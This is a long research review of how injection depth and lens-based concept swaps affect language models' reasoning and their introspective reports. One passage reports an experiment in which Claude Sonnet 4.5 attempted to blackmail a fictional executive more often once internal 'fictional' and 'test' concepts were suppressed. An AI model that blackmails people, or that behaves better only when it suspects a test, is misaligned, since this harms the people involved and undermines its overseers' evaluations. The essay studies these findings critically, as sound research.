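Yuan and Vlachos acknowledge a confound in how they built the vector. According to their appendix, both sets of examples were contradictions, but the successful ones ended with "contradiction" and the failures with "entailment". The difference between the averages would therefore include the difference between the labels. Another passage describes the successes as almost all entailments, which would produce a different vector. They did not measure how closely the vector aligned with the label directions in the vocabulary matrix, or test the vector with that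 component removed. A vector without that component might have done better at the same layer.

The effect of lower strengths is also unclear. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength restored the contradictions without ruining the other answers. But their table lists 100% accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0, on both the original test and an outside benchmark, and a collapse only at 1.5, the strength they chose. If these figures cover both contradictions and other questions, a weaker injection restored the contradictions without ruining the other answers. Their appendix suggests that the figures cover only contradictions, in which case they don't show whether the other answers were ruined.

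### Was the early injection comparable?

As a control, Yuan and Vlachos injected a vector at layer 2 instead of layer 13. Accuracy rose from 63.4% to 78.9%, but 3,465 correct answers became wrong. They conclude that early steering is weak and unspecific, and that late layers are where a vector can override the label.

The only injection size they give is a fixed length of 1.5, and they report no adjustment for the length of the residual stream at each layer. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, a model from the same family, the stream grows a hundredfold across its layers, so the early injection was probably much larger relative to the stream, and its side effects could come from its size.

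The side effects of the two injections aren't comparable either. The late injection had none on the original test only because the researchers switched it off for questions the model already answered well. Without that switch, overall accuracy was 68.3%, slightly below the unsteered 69.6%. The early injection evidently had no such switch, and it raised accuracy, although from a different baseline. This control is therefore poor evidence that early steering is less specific.

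The evidence that late injection merely pushes the answer depends heavily on one layer of this small Llama model. Qwen-3.5-9B answered only 45.2% of the entailment questions correctly before injection, so it had no ability on this task for the injection to disrupt. A related test on more natural sentences supports the Llama result, with accuracy falling from at least 95% to 35.4%. Together with the label-token experiment, this is good evidence that the vector pushed the answer at layer 13. It doesn't show that every late injection would do so, or that an early one would repair the reasoning.

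### Changing the question after the injection

Both papers imply that a researcher can test whether later computation uses the concept by keeping the injection fixed, changing what the model has to do next, and checking whether the effect changes in line with the concept's meaning. Swapping the intermediate concept in a two-step question applies this test to facts the model has already learned.

A yes-or-no version of the kettle test would ask whether the person sounds cheerful and, in a separate run, whether they sound miserable. If the model uses the injected joy, "yes" should become more likely in the first run and less likely in the second, whereas a push towards "yes" would make it more likely in both. A good control would be to bias the model directly towards "yes", tune that bias to match the injection's effect on the first question, and compare the two effects on the second.

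Function vectors pass an easy version of this test, since the antonym vector produces different answers for different words. They failed a harder version, in which Shih and colleagues assigned the right and wrong answers to two arbitrary labels and then reversed the assignment. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment in 93% of cases and Llama in 70%. Reversing the assignment did not reverse the effect of steering, and the part of the effect that depended on the assignment pushed slightly against the correct label in both models. The vectors therefore don't carry a general signal for "the correct answer", but they came from prompts whose answers were ordinary words, so they may just not extend to this format.

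New evidence can also change a model's later predictions. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the results of coin tosses and asked them to predict more. Someone who starts with no view about the coin and sees 48 heads in 64 tosses should put the probability of heads at 49/66, or 74%. After 16 more tosses with only 4 heads, this should fall only to 53/82, or 65%, because the earlier tosses still count.

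Li and colleagues added a steering vector a quarter or half of the way through the layers to give models the same prediction that a record of tosses would. In two models with 8 billion parameters, sixteen new observations undid the effect, but a neutral passage of the same length did not. The vector had changed the current answer without giving it the weight that a record of tosses would have. In a third model, which uses a different mechanism in place of most attention layers, the effect persisted.

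*Hidden APIs in Language Models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version, in which the researcher records a state before choosing the model's next operation, such as comparing, inverting or verifying something. Two states count as equivalent only if they lead to similar answers across all the operations. This could distinguish two injections that affect the first question in the same way but later ones differently.

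Few experiments of this kind compare layers, but *MetaOthello* (2026) comes close. The researchers trained an eight-layer model on versions of Othello that used different notations for the moves, then rotated the model's internal state to convert it from one notation to the other. At layers 1–7, the rotation worked well throughout the game. After layer 8, it worked at the first prediction but got worse as the game went on, because it could only relabel an answer that earlier layers had already worked out in the old notation.

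## Swapping one concept for another and watching which tasks change

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider, although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If a researcher replaces the model's representation of "spider" with that of "ant", and later layers use the concept, the answer should change from 8 to 6. A vector that only made the word "ant" more likely would not produce a 6.

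Claude Sonnet 4.5 did answer 6 after this edit, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiment with many other concepts and tasks. In some tasks, the concept was just as easy to read, but swapping it changed nothing.

### Reading and writing in the same coordinates

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens's direction for each token, such as "spider", both to read the concept and to edit it. In the layer sweep by Wang and colleagues, the probe may have detected joy along a different direction from the one they injected.

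The edit here swaps the amounts of spider and ant in the state. Because the two directions overlap, the dot product with each direction doesn't give the correct amount. Suppose both directions have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6, and the state contains 5 units of spider and no ant. Its dot product with the ant direction is still 3. Solving for both amounts together gives the correct values, 5 and 0. After the swap, the amounts are 0 and 5, and the dot products change from 5 and 3 to 3 and 5.

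The length of the edit is the difference between the two amounts times the distance between the two directions, here about 4.5. The model's own representation of the concept therefore limits the size of a swap, so a swap, like a natural-scale injection, does little at a layer where the concept has not formed yet.

Most of the swaps also cover every token position and a band of layers. This makes it harder for later layers to restore the original concept, but a successful swap then rarely shows which layer mattered.

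### Does the model use the intermediate step?

Gurnee and colleagues tested 50 two-step questions like the one about the spider, choosing each replacement concept at random from the same category. The answer implied by the new concept became the model's top-ranked answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With so few questions, the gap between Haiku and the larger models could be due to chance. Swaps along logit lens or tuned lens directions succeeded less often in all three models.

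In the successful trials with Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer. At the depths in between, the model represented the spider but did not yet have a usable 8, which is evidence against the idea that the spider direction already contains some of the answer. If the spider direction overlapped with the direction for "8", and ant with "6", swapping spider for ant could change the answer without any reasoning about legs. But the 8 would then be present as soon as the spider was, so swapping 8 for 6 directly should start working at the same depth.

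The earlier arithmetic example, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 = 49, provides more specific evidence. Its intermediate results are 21 and 42. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63 in Sonnet 4.5, the model's top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The answers differed because different steps remained after each swap. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" also gave 70, or 21 × 3 + 7.

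Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, which suggests that the model does the first addition using representations the lens does not capture. Swapping the final 7 made the answer implied by the swap more likely, but 49 remained the most likely answer.

Gurnee and colleagues also edited this calculation one layer at a time in Opus 4.5, without using the lens. They took the model's average state when the first result was another number, subtracted its average state when the result was 21, and added the difference at a single layer. This flipped the answer only at around 71% depth. The corresponding edit to 42 worked at around 79%, and the edit to 49 only in the last few layers. Each edit worked at the depth where its number reached the top of the lens readout.

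Changing a result therefore matters only within a limited range of layers. In earlier layers, the natural difference between the averages may be too small to have an effect, and by later layers the model has presumably already used the number. This is some of the clearest evidence that depth matters, but the best depth depends on the step of the calculation, so it can't be a fixed property of the model.

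A swap can also change words other than the concepts' names. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." After the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", it wrote "morning light" instead. Since "morning" comes before "light" and suits it, the model must have used the planned rhyme to choose the words leading up to it.

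In another example, the model had chosen option A and was then told that the outcome had made it either happy or sad. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one. Exchanging these words' directions between the two cases changed the model's choice from A to B in the happy case and from B to A in the sad case, so the effect can't have been a fixed push towards one letter.

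### The same swap in different questions

If a concept is available for general use, one edit should change the answers to many different questions. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the concept of France with China while the model processed prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and got Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, adds that the currency became the yuan. Anthropic argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit would have changed at most one answer. This is too strong, because the swap covered every position over many layers and would have changed several copies at once if they all lay along the same direction.

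The full test used four kinds of concept, four questions about each and 12 pairs of concepts per question. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling its strength raised this to 101. At normal strength, it succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries and 0 of 48 for number words, with months and animals in between.

Swaps worked best when the original concept was strongly present along its lens direction. This is partly because of the swap's arithmetic, since a weakly present concept produces a small edit. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, and the intended answer often appeared lower in its ranking, which is consistent with an edit that was in the right direction but too small.

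Swapping the number words may have failed because the model handles small numbers elsewhere, or because its working representation of "four" doesn't match the lens direction for that token. Swapping also failed for numbers written in the arithmetic prompt, but it worked for numbers the model had computed.

The lens also has no direction for concepts that take several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues made directions for these by averaging the model's states at the end of passages that led up to a particular word, then adjusting the result to separate those passages from others. With these directions, swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, but swapping the lens directions for the fragments "tch" and "beeth" did not. Across 112 pairs of concepts, ordinary lens swaps succeeded much less often when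 the concept's name took more than one token, while swaps along the averaged directions kept working. A failed swap may therefore only mean that the researcher edited the wrong direction.

### A Spanish passage and four tasks

The most direct evidence that depth alone doesn't decide the outcome comes from an experiment in which researchers changed only the task. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish without naming the language, then replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" at the tokens of the question that followed.

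| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the passage. If the model had relied on the edited language, it should have taken the passage to be French and found nothing odd about the sentence.

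Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the lens readout at similar rates in all four tasks, so the readout would not have predicted which answers the swap changed. The swap changed nearly every answer when the model had to name the language or use it to look up something else, such as the word for "hello" or the old currency. It had hardly any effect when the model had to continue the text or notice the foreign sentence. The edit was the same kind each time, so differences in depth can't explain why only some answers changed.

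This argument has a gap because the researchers made the swap in the question and left the passage unedited. The model could still use the passage's Spanish words when it continued the text. It could also have used them to name the language, but evidently didn't, so the task still affected which information the model used. But the experiment doesn't show that the continuation would have stayed the same if the researchers had edited the passage itself.

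A companion experiment did edit every position. The model read text with a fixed line width and had to continue it, state the number of characters in a line, or give the first letter of that number. The researchers swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding one in the sixties. In one passage, the stated length changed from 46 to 65 and the first letter from F to S, but the model still broke its lines in the same place. Eleven passages gave the same pattern. However, the lens showed almost no numbers while the model was continuing the text, so there was little to swap. The model was tracking line length in some other form, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether changing a readable number would have moved the line break.

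Gurnee and colleagues describe the unaffected tasks as automatic and the affected ones as flexible. To test this more broadly, they removed the ten most active lens directions at each position across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was already likely to write next. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage were nearly unaffected. Summaries, translations, trivia answers and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on mathematics problems dropped much less when the model could write out its steps.

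The trivia result fits the distinction poorly, since the paper also lists simple factual recall among the automatic tasks. The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict which category a new task will fall into. They suggest that "automatic" tasks could be defined as those that don't depend on the lens directions, but then the claim that automatic tasks don't need those directions would be circular.

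### Which part of a concept vector does the work?

An ordinary concept vector contains much more than its lens direction. Gurnee and colleagues made vectors from prompts of the form "Tell me about {concept}", subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. They then approximated each vector as a sum of 16 lens directions. This sum, the lens component, accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

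To compare the lens component with the remainder, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. With the edits rescaled to equal size, swapping along the lens component put the replacement among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Swapping along pure lens directions did so in 88%.

They also injected each part while the model read a message saying that someone might have implanted a thought, as in the earlier "lightning" example. The lens component led the model to name the concept nearly as often as the pure lens direction did. The remainder rarely did so, even at several times the strength. The model can report the concept only if attention carries it from the user's message to the answer. When the researchers disabled the 1% of middle-band attention heads best suited to copying lens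 directions between positions, the rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling randomly chosen heads from the same layers did not reduce it. The selected heads were mostly in the first half of the band, so injecting the concept into the user's message at a later layer would probably be much less effective, although the researchers did not test this.

The large gap between the two components comes partly from how the lens works. The researchers chose its directions for their average effect on the model's words, so these directions are naturally good at making the model say a word. Two-step questions are a fairer test, because the researchers edit the concept "ant" and look for a different word, "6".

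For those questions, they built a vector for each unspoken concept from prompts that implied it in different ways. Its lens component held roughly 10–15% of the variance. Over 90 questions, swapping this component changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, about the same as swapping the pure lens directions (60%). Swapping the remainder worked 28% of the time, so it also affected reasoning, and much more than it affected reports.

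Much of that effect seems to pass through the lens directions later on. When the researchers swapped the remainder but held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values, success fell from 28% to 6%. In the experiment on naming a sport or other item, the same control reduced the remainder's effect to zero. However, holding the coordinates fixed both blocks the effect from passing through the lens directions and keeps the original concept present at full strength. If the swap replaces China with France in the remainder, for example, China remains in the lens coordinates and competes with France. The drop to 6% may therefore overstate how much of the effect normally passes through the lens directions.

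These results help explain how a concept can be readable at a layer where it doesn't affect the answer. A probe can detect a concept from any part of its vector, including the large part that has little influence on the model's reports. Two injections of the same size at the same layer can have very different effects if only one lies along the lens directions.

### Early layers for avoiding a word, late layers for saying it

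An experiment in the appendix of *Verbalizable Representations* compares two depths directly. The model read a sentence that hinted at a concept, such as one that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and climbing a well-known iron tower, but never France. It then had to name either the country the sentence described or a different one. To avoid France, the model has to recognise it and then choose another country.

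Gurnee and colleagues used 63 items for which the model gave the implied concept with a probability of at least 85% when asked for it and at most 15% when asked to avoid it. They then removed the concept's lens direction either early in the middle band, at 38–54% depth, or late, at 75–92%.

Removing "France" from the late layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions, as expected if the late direction mainly pushes the model towards the word. Removing it from the early layers left naming almost unchanged, but when the model was supposed to avoid France, the probability that it said "France" rose about fivefold. Removing an equal amount of a different country's direction raised this probability only slightly, so general damage doesn't account for the result.

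Removing the early representation made "France" *more* likely. If that representation had been promoting the word, removing it would have made the word less likely, so the model must have been using it to work out which word to avoid. In this task, the same concept guided a later choice at one depth and promoted its own name at another.

It is less clear why early removal didn't hurt naming. Later layers may have rebuilt the concept of France from the croissants and the Louvre, soon enough for the model to name it but too late for the model to suppress it. The researchers did not test the layers between 54% and 75%, so the experiment doesn't show where the concept's role changes. They also removed a concept the model had already formed, which leaves open whether adding "France" early to a neutral sentence would make the model avoid it.

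The idea for this test came from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation. Their comments appear with other reviews in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Psychologists treat a person's ability to withhold a primed answer as a sign of deliberate control. Dehaene and Naccache read the result as evidence that the early representation specifically helps suppress the obvious response.

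### Outside criticism and replication

Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, broaden the concern about how the lens is built in their contribution to the *External commentary*. They point out that a method for finding directions that affect future words should be expected to find influential directions, even if each one works differently. They accept that some concepts are unusually available for reporting and reasoning, but are less convinced that these concepts all depend on a shared mechanism. If they don't, a layer that works well for countries may work poorly for moods.

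Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the swaps in two-step questions persuasive, especially the "repeat" and "switch" example. He was more cautious about edits made throughout a long reply. In one such experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive. When they removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the share of replies in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

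The model may no longer have recognised the scenario as fictional. Nanda suggests a simpler explanation, that the edit may have stopped the model from writing words like "test", and their absence then changed the rest of its reasoning. This is the difficulty with long steered answers described at the start. A useful control would be to ban the same words from the output without editing the internal state, and count the blackmail attempts again.

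Nanda and two colleagues, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, also repeated several of the experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. They built their lens from 25 prompts instead of a thousand, which Anthropic's own tests suggest should make little difference. The results were mixed:

| Experiment | Result in Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | Weak effect in the expected direction |
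| Questions that pass through another language | Replicated for both reading and swapping |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Failed to replicate |

The two-step result matters most, because the timing argument depends on separating the intermediate concept from the answer. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy. For a pair like France and Paris, the model might represent Paris as roughly "France" plus "capital city", so swapping the country would also swap much of the answer. He says the failures on rhymes and arithmetic may come from errors in the replication or from Qwen being a weaker model. Until someone repeats these tests with harder questions, the best evidence for a gap between the two steps comes only from Claude.

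*J-Space* (2026), a smaller independent check, reproduced the spider readout but did not attempt the swap. It applied the Jacobian lens to Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, and found "spiders" at the top of the readout in layers 22–24, before words such as "legs" appeared at layer 25.

Nanda's group also found an effect in Qwen that looks like a change of interpretation. On ambiguous sentences, the lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean". The researchers subtracted these tokens' directions while the model read "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Normally the model recognised the pun on "beat", but in an example they selected, the steered model praised the egg's nutritional value instead. Across 50 replies to each of six prompts involving puns, wordplay or rhyme, subtracting these directions reduced recognition more than the comparison vectors did.

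They chose prompts in which the tokens were prominent and used the strongest injection that left the replies coherent, so some of the effect could be subtle damage to the model. Steering at any single token position did not work. The effect appeared only when they edited the punctuation and the tokens after it together, or, for the rhymes, every position.

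## Asking the model what was injected

Researchers can also tell a model that they may have altered its internal state and ask whether a concept was injected, which concept it was, or where in the text the injection happened. The injection depth that works best for these reports varies widely, from the first layer to about two thirds of the way up the model.

### Noticing a concept before naming it

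In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. Lindsey made each concept vector from a "Tell me about {word}" prompt, using the recipe described earlier. The injection started just before the question and continued throughout the reply. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought before first mentioning the concept, and named the right concept.

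At the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. Injecting at later layers sometimes made the model mention the concept without reporting an injection, or report the injection only after mentioning the concept. In one reply it denied detecting anything, compared its mental state to "my typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself. The late injection seems to have made the model output a word, which it then read in its own reply.

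The order matters because adding a "bread" direction at a late layer can unsurprisingly make the model say "bread", as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) points out. The injection could also work less directly, if claiming to detect a thought is the model's easiest way to get to the word. To test this, Lindsey told the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and the success rate hardly changed (18%). The same vectors did not make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no".

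It is harder to tell why the peak falls where it does, because Lindsey extracted a new vector at each layer and multiplied it by the same factor. The vector's direction and length therefore changed along with the injection layer.

Two experiments on Opus 4.1 are more informative, because both injected the vector at the words of a sentence but then gave the model different tasks. In one, the model had to say what word it was thinking about, or copy out the sentence. In the other, Lindsey wrote an unrelated word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. Without an injection, the model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected "bread" into the earlier sentence, the model more often accepted the word as its own, sometimes with an invented reason. Injecting a different concept, or injecting "bread" after the reply, did not have this effect.

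Injection worked best for the first task at the same layer as before, two-thirds of the way through the model. For the second task, it worked best slightly over halfway through and was not effective at the two-thirds layer. Both tasks used the same vectors at the same position, so the best layer depended on how the model had to use the concept.

### A false peak in the early layers

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, a bias towards "yes" can look like an effect of depth. The researchers injected concepts into a sentence in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and asked the model whether it detected a thought there. They counted a detection whenever the injection raised the score of "yes" relative to "no". By this measure, the strongest injection at layer 0 was detected 97.3% of the time.

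However, the same injection moved the scores towards "yes" by almost the same amount for the detection question (3.19 points) as for factual questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater (3.22 points). The model normally favoured "no" on the detection question by 3.96 points, so on average it would still have answered "no".

This bias varied by layer. Averaged over strengths, the shift was 1.65 points at layer 0 and 0.49 at layer 4, and it was slightly negative from layer 8 onwards. Without the factual questions, a layer sweep would have suggested that only early injections are easy to detect.

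Lindsey's control showed no such bias in Claude, so the result for this much smaller model doesn't overturn the 20% figure. But it does show that every layer in a sweep needs its own control.

### Finding the altered sentence

The researchers gave the same Llama model a second test, in which a bias towards "yes" couldn't help it. They injected a concept into one of ten numbered sentences and had the model complete a reply that named the sentence. Injecting at layer 2 gave 88% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. The model succeeded mostly with injections in layers 0–5, and its accuracy was at or below chance from layer 11 onwards. It could also tell which of two sentences had the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy at layer 3 but no better than chance from layer 15 onwards.

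Locating an injection requires more processing in the layers after it than naming the injected concept does. A vector for "origami" does not by itself raise the score of "4", so attention has to carry some trace of the disturbance from the fourth sentence to the end of the prompt, and later layers have to turn that trace into a number. In a version with five sentences, the researchers injected at layer 2 and applied the logit lens at the end of the prompt. The lens gave the right sentence 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20.

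Naming the concept, by contrast, favours late injection. A late vector already points towards the word, and in Lindsey's main experiment the injected vector was present at every token of the reply. An early vector may not represent the concept, because Lindsey takes the vector from the token just before the reply, and in the first few layers attention may have brought little information about the word to that token. Such a vector could still disturb a sentence enough for the model to locate that sentence.

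In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) traced how information about the injection's location reaches the answer in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They injected a concept at one of ten tokens, and the model had to give that token's label or answer "none". The models gave the right label in 44–66% of trials on average, but these figures cover only concepts that had done well in an earlier screening.

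Replacing attention heads' outputs with those from another run revealed two groups of heads. In the middle layers, 32 "gate" heads affected whether the model reported any position. One or two "router" heads in a later layer affected which position it named. When the gate outputs came from an injection at one token and the router outputs from an injection at another, the model named the router's token in about 38–40% of trials and the gate's token in only 3–5%. Restoring the gate heads' normal outputs made the model answer "none" more often, even when the router heads still carried the location.

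In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gate heads are in layers 13–16 and the router head is in layer 17. The router head attends mainly to the token just after the altered one, so an earlier layer must first copy the signal to that token. This extra step could explain why locating an altered sentence in the same model already fails at layer 11. Zou and colleagues injected at only one layer per model, so they didn't test where injection stops working.

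The size of the injection could also explain part of the drop, because *Detecting the Disturbance* used absolute lengths. Its best injection, of length 5, was about twice as long as the stream at layer 2, according to a measurement by Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. The longest injection tested was 20, so a later layer could have received an injection as large relative to its stream only if that stream was at most about four times as long as the one at layer 2.

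### A probe and the model on the same trials

Rubin and colleagues fixed the relative norm and compared a probe with the model's own answers on the same trials. They used OLMo 3 32B, a 64-layer model with published weights from many stages of training. The model read nine numbered sentences and had to say which one the researchers had altered. Half the injections were concept vectors and half were random directions.

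The injected vector was four times as long as the typical state at its layer. A vector of that length, added at right angles to the state, turns it by about 76°, compared with 7° in the emotion experiments described earlier. A linear probe read the state at layer 24 on the last token of the prompt, where the model gives its answer.

| Stage of training | Injected at | Probe | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
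| After 8.4 billion tokens | Layer 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | Layer 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | Layer 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Guessing would give 11.1% accuracy. Moving the injection from layer 0 to layer 6 lowered the accuracy of the model's reports by 52 points, but the probe's by only 16. A smaller relative norm can't explain the drops, since it was the same at both layers.

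The comparison still favours layer 0, because Rubin and colleagues chose the setting after a sweep in which layer 0 at this strength gave the released model its best score. The same choice won on each split of the data, so the 89.6% is unlikely to be luck. But a different strength might work better at layer 6, so the 37.7% may understate what the model can report when a concept is injected there.

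Injection at layer 0 is also unusual because a vector four times as long as the stream obscures the identity of each token. Every later layer then processes a sentence with badly corrupted words. Detecting that sentence may be much like spotting gibberish in a text, which requires no special access to internal states. Rubin and colleagues cite research showing that general anomaly detection can solve some tests of this kind.

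The probe has an advantage over the model because it learned from 288 labelled trials, while the model had no examples, and because it can use any trace that differs between the nine sentences. Even when the model's weights were still random, before training, a probe identified the right sentence 37.2% of the time. Some of the location information is therefore a by-product of the architecture, and the model may never have learned to use it.

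The gap between readout and report is clearest after 8.4 billion tokens of training, but this may be because the model, which had seen only a tiny fraction of its training data, could not yet answer questions like this at all.

### Seen or thought?

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, ran a similar test on models that process images as well as text. Their main model, Gemma-3-27B, has 62 layers and represents an image as 256 tokens. On each trial, it had to name the main object in the image, say whether it detected an injected thought, and name that thought.

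They injected text vectors, made with Lindsey's recipe, into the tokens of the answer, and visual vectors into the image tokens of a plain grey image. To make the visual vector for "pizza", they averaged the model's state over the image tokens of a pizza picture and subtracted the average for all the concepts' pictures. They set the length of each injected vector relative to that of the residual stream.

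| Injection | Layer 21 | Layer 29 | Layer 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual vector in the image: concept reported as seen | 47% | No effect | No effect |
| Text vector in the answer: concept reported as a thought | 0% | Up to 16% | 38% |

The visual injection also worked at layer 5, where the model reported seeing the concept in 62% of trials with a larger injection. It did not work at layer 0. The model almost never described a visual concept as an injected thought.

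Another experiment helps explain why the visual injection stops working. A photograph of a real object normally suppressed reports of injected thoughts. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues replaced the model's internal states for the photograph with those for the grey image from a chosen layer upwards. Starting at layer 15 removed the suppression, but starting at layer 25 did not. The text positions had evidently received the relevant information from the image by then, so a pizza vector added to the image tokens at layer 29 comes too late, as we would expect from the kettle example.

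This is the most direct evidence that injection depth can determine whether a model treats an injected concept as part of its input. One weakness is that the model had to say what it saw before it reported any thoughts, so a general tendency to say "pizza" would also have looked like a report of something it saw.

In further tests on 108 real photographs, 87% of captions mentioned an object that was not in the photograph when a visual vector was injected at layer 21, and none did without the vector. But when the researchers asked directly whether the object was there, the share of "yes" answers rose only from 7% to between 12% and 19%. Injecting an unrelated concept or a random direction had a similar effect on the answers. If the model had fully taken the photograph to contain the object, it should have said so both in the caption and when asked directly.

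The text injections, this time with relative norms matched, support Lindsey's peak at about two thirds depth. The best layer, 37, is at 60% depth. At a relative norm of 0.2, the average text vector was about 11 times its natural length at layer 21 and only 2.5 times at layer 37, so the injection at layer 21 is unlikely to have failed because it was too small.

The researchers checked whether the vector simply made the model say the word. When they asked for the first word that came to mind, rather than asking about an injected thought, Gemma-3-27B named the concept in 3.3% of trials, compared with 31.3% in the main task under the same strict scoring. Only this model showed the advantage. Four others did no better in the main task than on the first-word question, and a fifth couldn't follow that question's format.

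Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues chose the layer and strength using 50 concepts and then tested 100 new ones. Success fell only from 38% to 33%, so choosing the best setting had not inflated the result by much. The best layer depended on the image. With the grey image, the success rate was 34.7% at layer 37 and 8.0% at layer 33. With an unrelated object in view, it was 2.7% at layer 37 and 8.7% at layer 33.

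### Detecting an injection without identifying it

A model may report that something was injected without correctly identifying the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's main test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In Qwen, detection peaked at 53.9% with injection at layer 30, while correct identification peaked at 13.9% with injection at layer 70. In Llama, detection peaked at 31.7% and correct identification at 12.9%, both with injection at layer 30.

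When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect a disturbance without access to its content, and that when they name the concept correctly, it is because the vector made that word more likely.

They tested this by stopping the injection at the end of the user's message. Detection in Qwen barely changed. Mentions of the concept fell sharply for injections at layers 50–90, but not for those at layers 20–40. At the later layers, the word appeared largely because the vector was still present while the model wrote. At the earlier layers, injecting during the prompt alone was enough, presumably because attention carried the concept forward. That explanation fits the drop in Claude's correct reports when researchers disabled a few attention heads. The test doesn't settle whether the model recognised the concept or was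 just more likely to say its name.

The detection rates somewhat overstate how well the models detect injections. Lederman and Mahowald also showed the models a transcript of the experiment and asked whether a *different* model had received an injection. At many layers, the models said yes as often as they did about themselves, even though they had no evidence about the other model. They had shown no bias toward yes on ordinary factual questions, so the bias seems to come from questions framed like the experiment.

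With strong injections at layers 20–35, Qwen reported injections in itself more often than in the other model. But at layer 30 and the highest strength, it also falsely said it could feel its hands in 29% of coherent replies, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

The content of the vector seems to affect detection. In Gemma-3-27B, random directions of the same length produced no reports of a thought when Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected them into the answer, and Zou and colleagues found that their models located random injections less often than chance. OLMo located many random injections, but it had to pick a sentence and could not answer "none". The mechanism may therefore respond better to directions the model already uses, without passing on which concept they represent.

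### A signal that fades before the output

Whether a decoder finds a detection signal also depends on the layer it reads. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the first part of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, across layers 21–42 of 64. They removed the vector before asking the model about the injection, so the model could detect it only through attention to the earlier tokens.

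The probability of "yes" in the model's output barely changed, from 0.2% without an injection to 0.3% with one. But when applied to earlier layers, the logit lens showed the two probabilities diverging from around layer 48. The difference peaked at layers 58–62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection, and then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar pattern in their two models, in replies that denied any injection.

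Some of the signal could reach the output with the right prompt. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. Injection hardly changed the model's responses to questions with obvious answers, but it shifted responses by up to 25.8 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under some prompts, these responses shifted more than those to the detection question. Part of the effect may therefore be a bias that appears only when the model is unsure.

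A further test rules out both a bias towards "yes" and a simple push towards the concept's name. The model had to identify the injected concept by its number in a shuffled list of nine. With the best of 24 prompts, the logit lens at layer 62 recovered 1.66 bits of information about the concept, where 0 would mean guessing and 3.17 would mean perfect identification. The lens almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". The information about the concept declined in the final layers.

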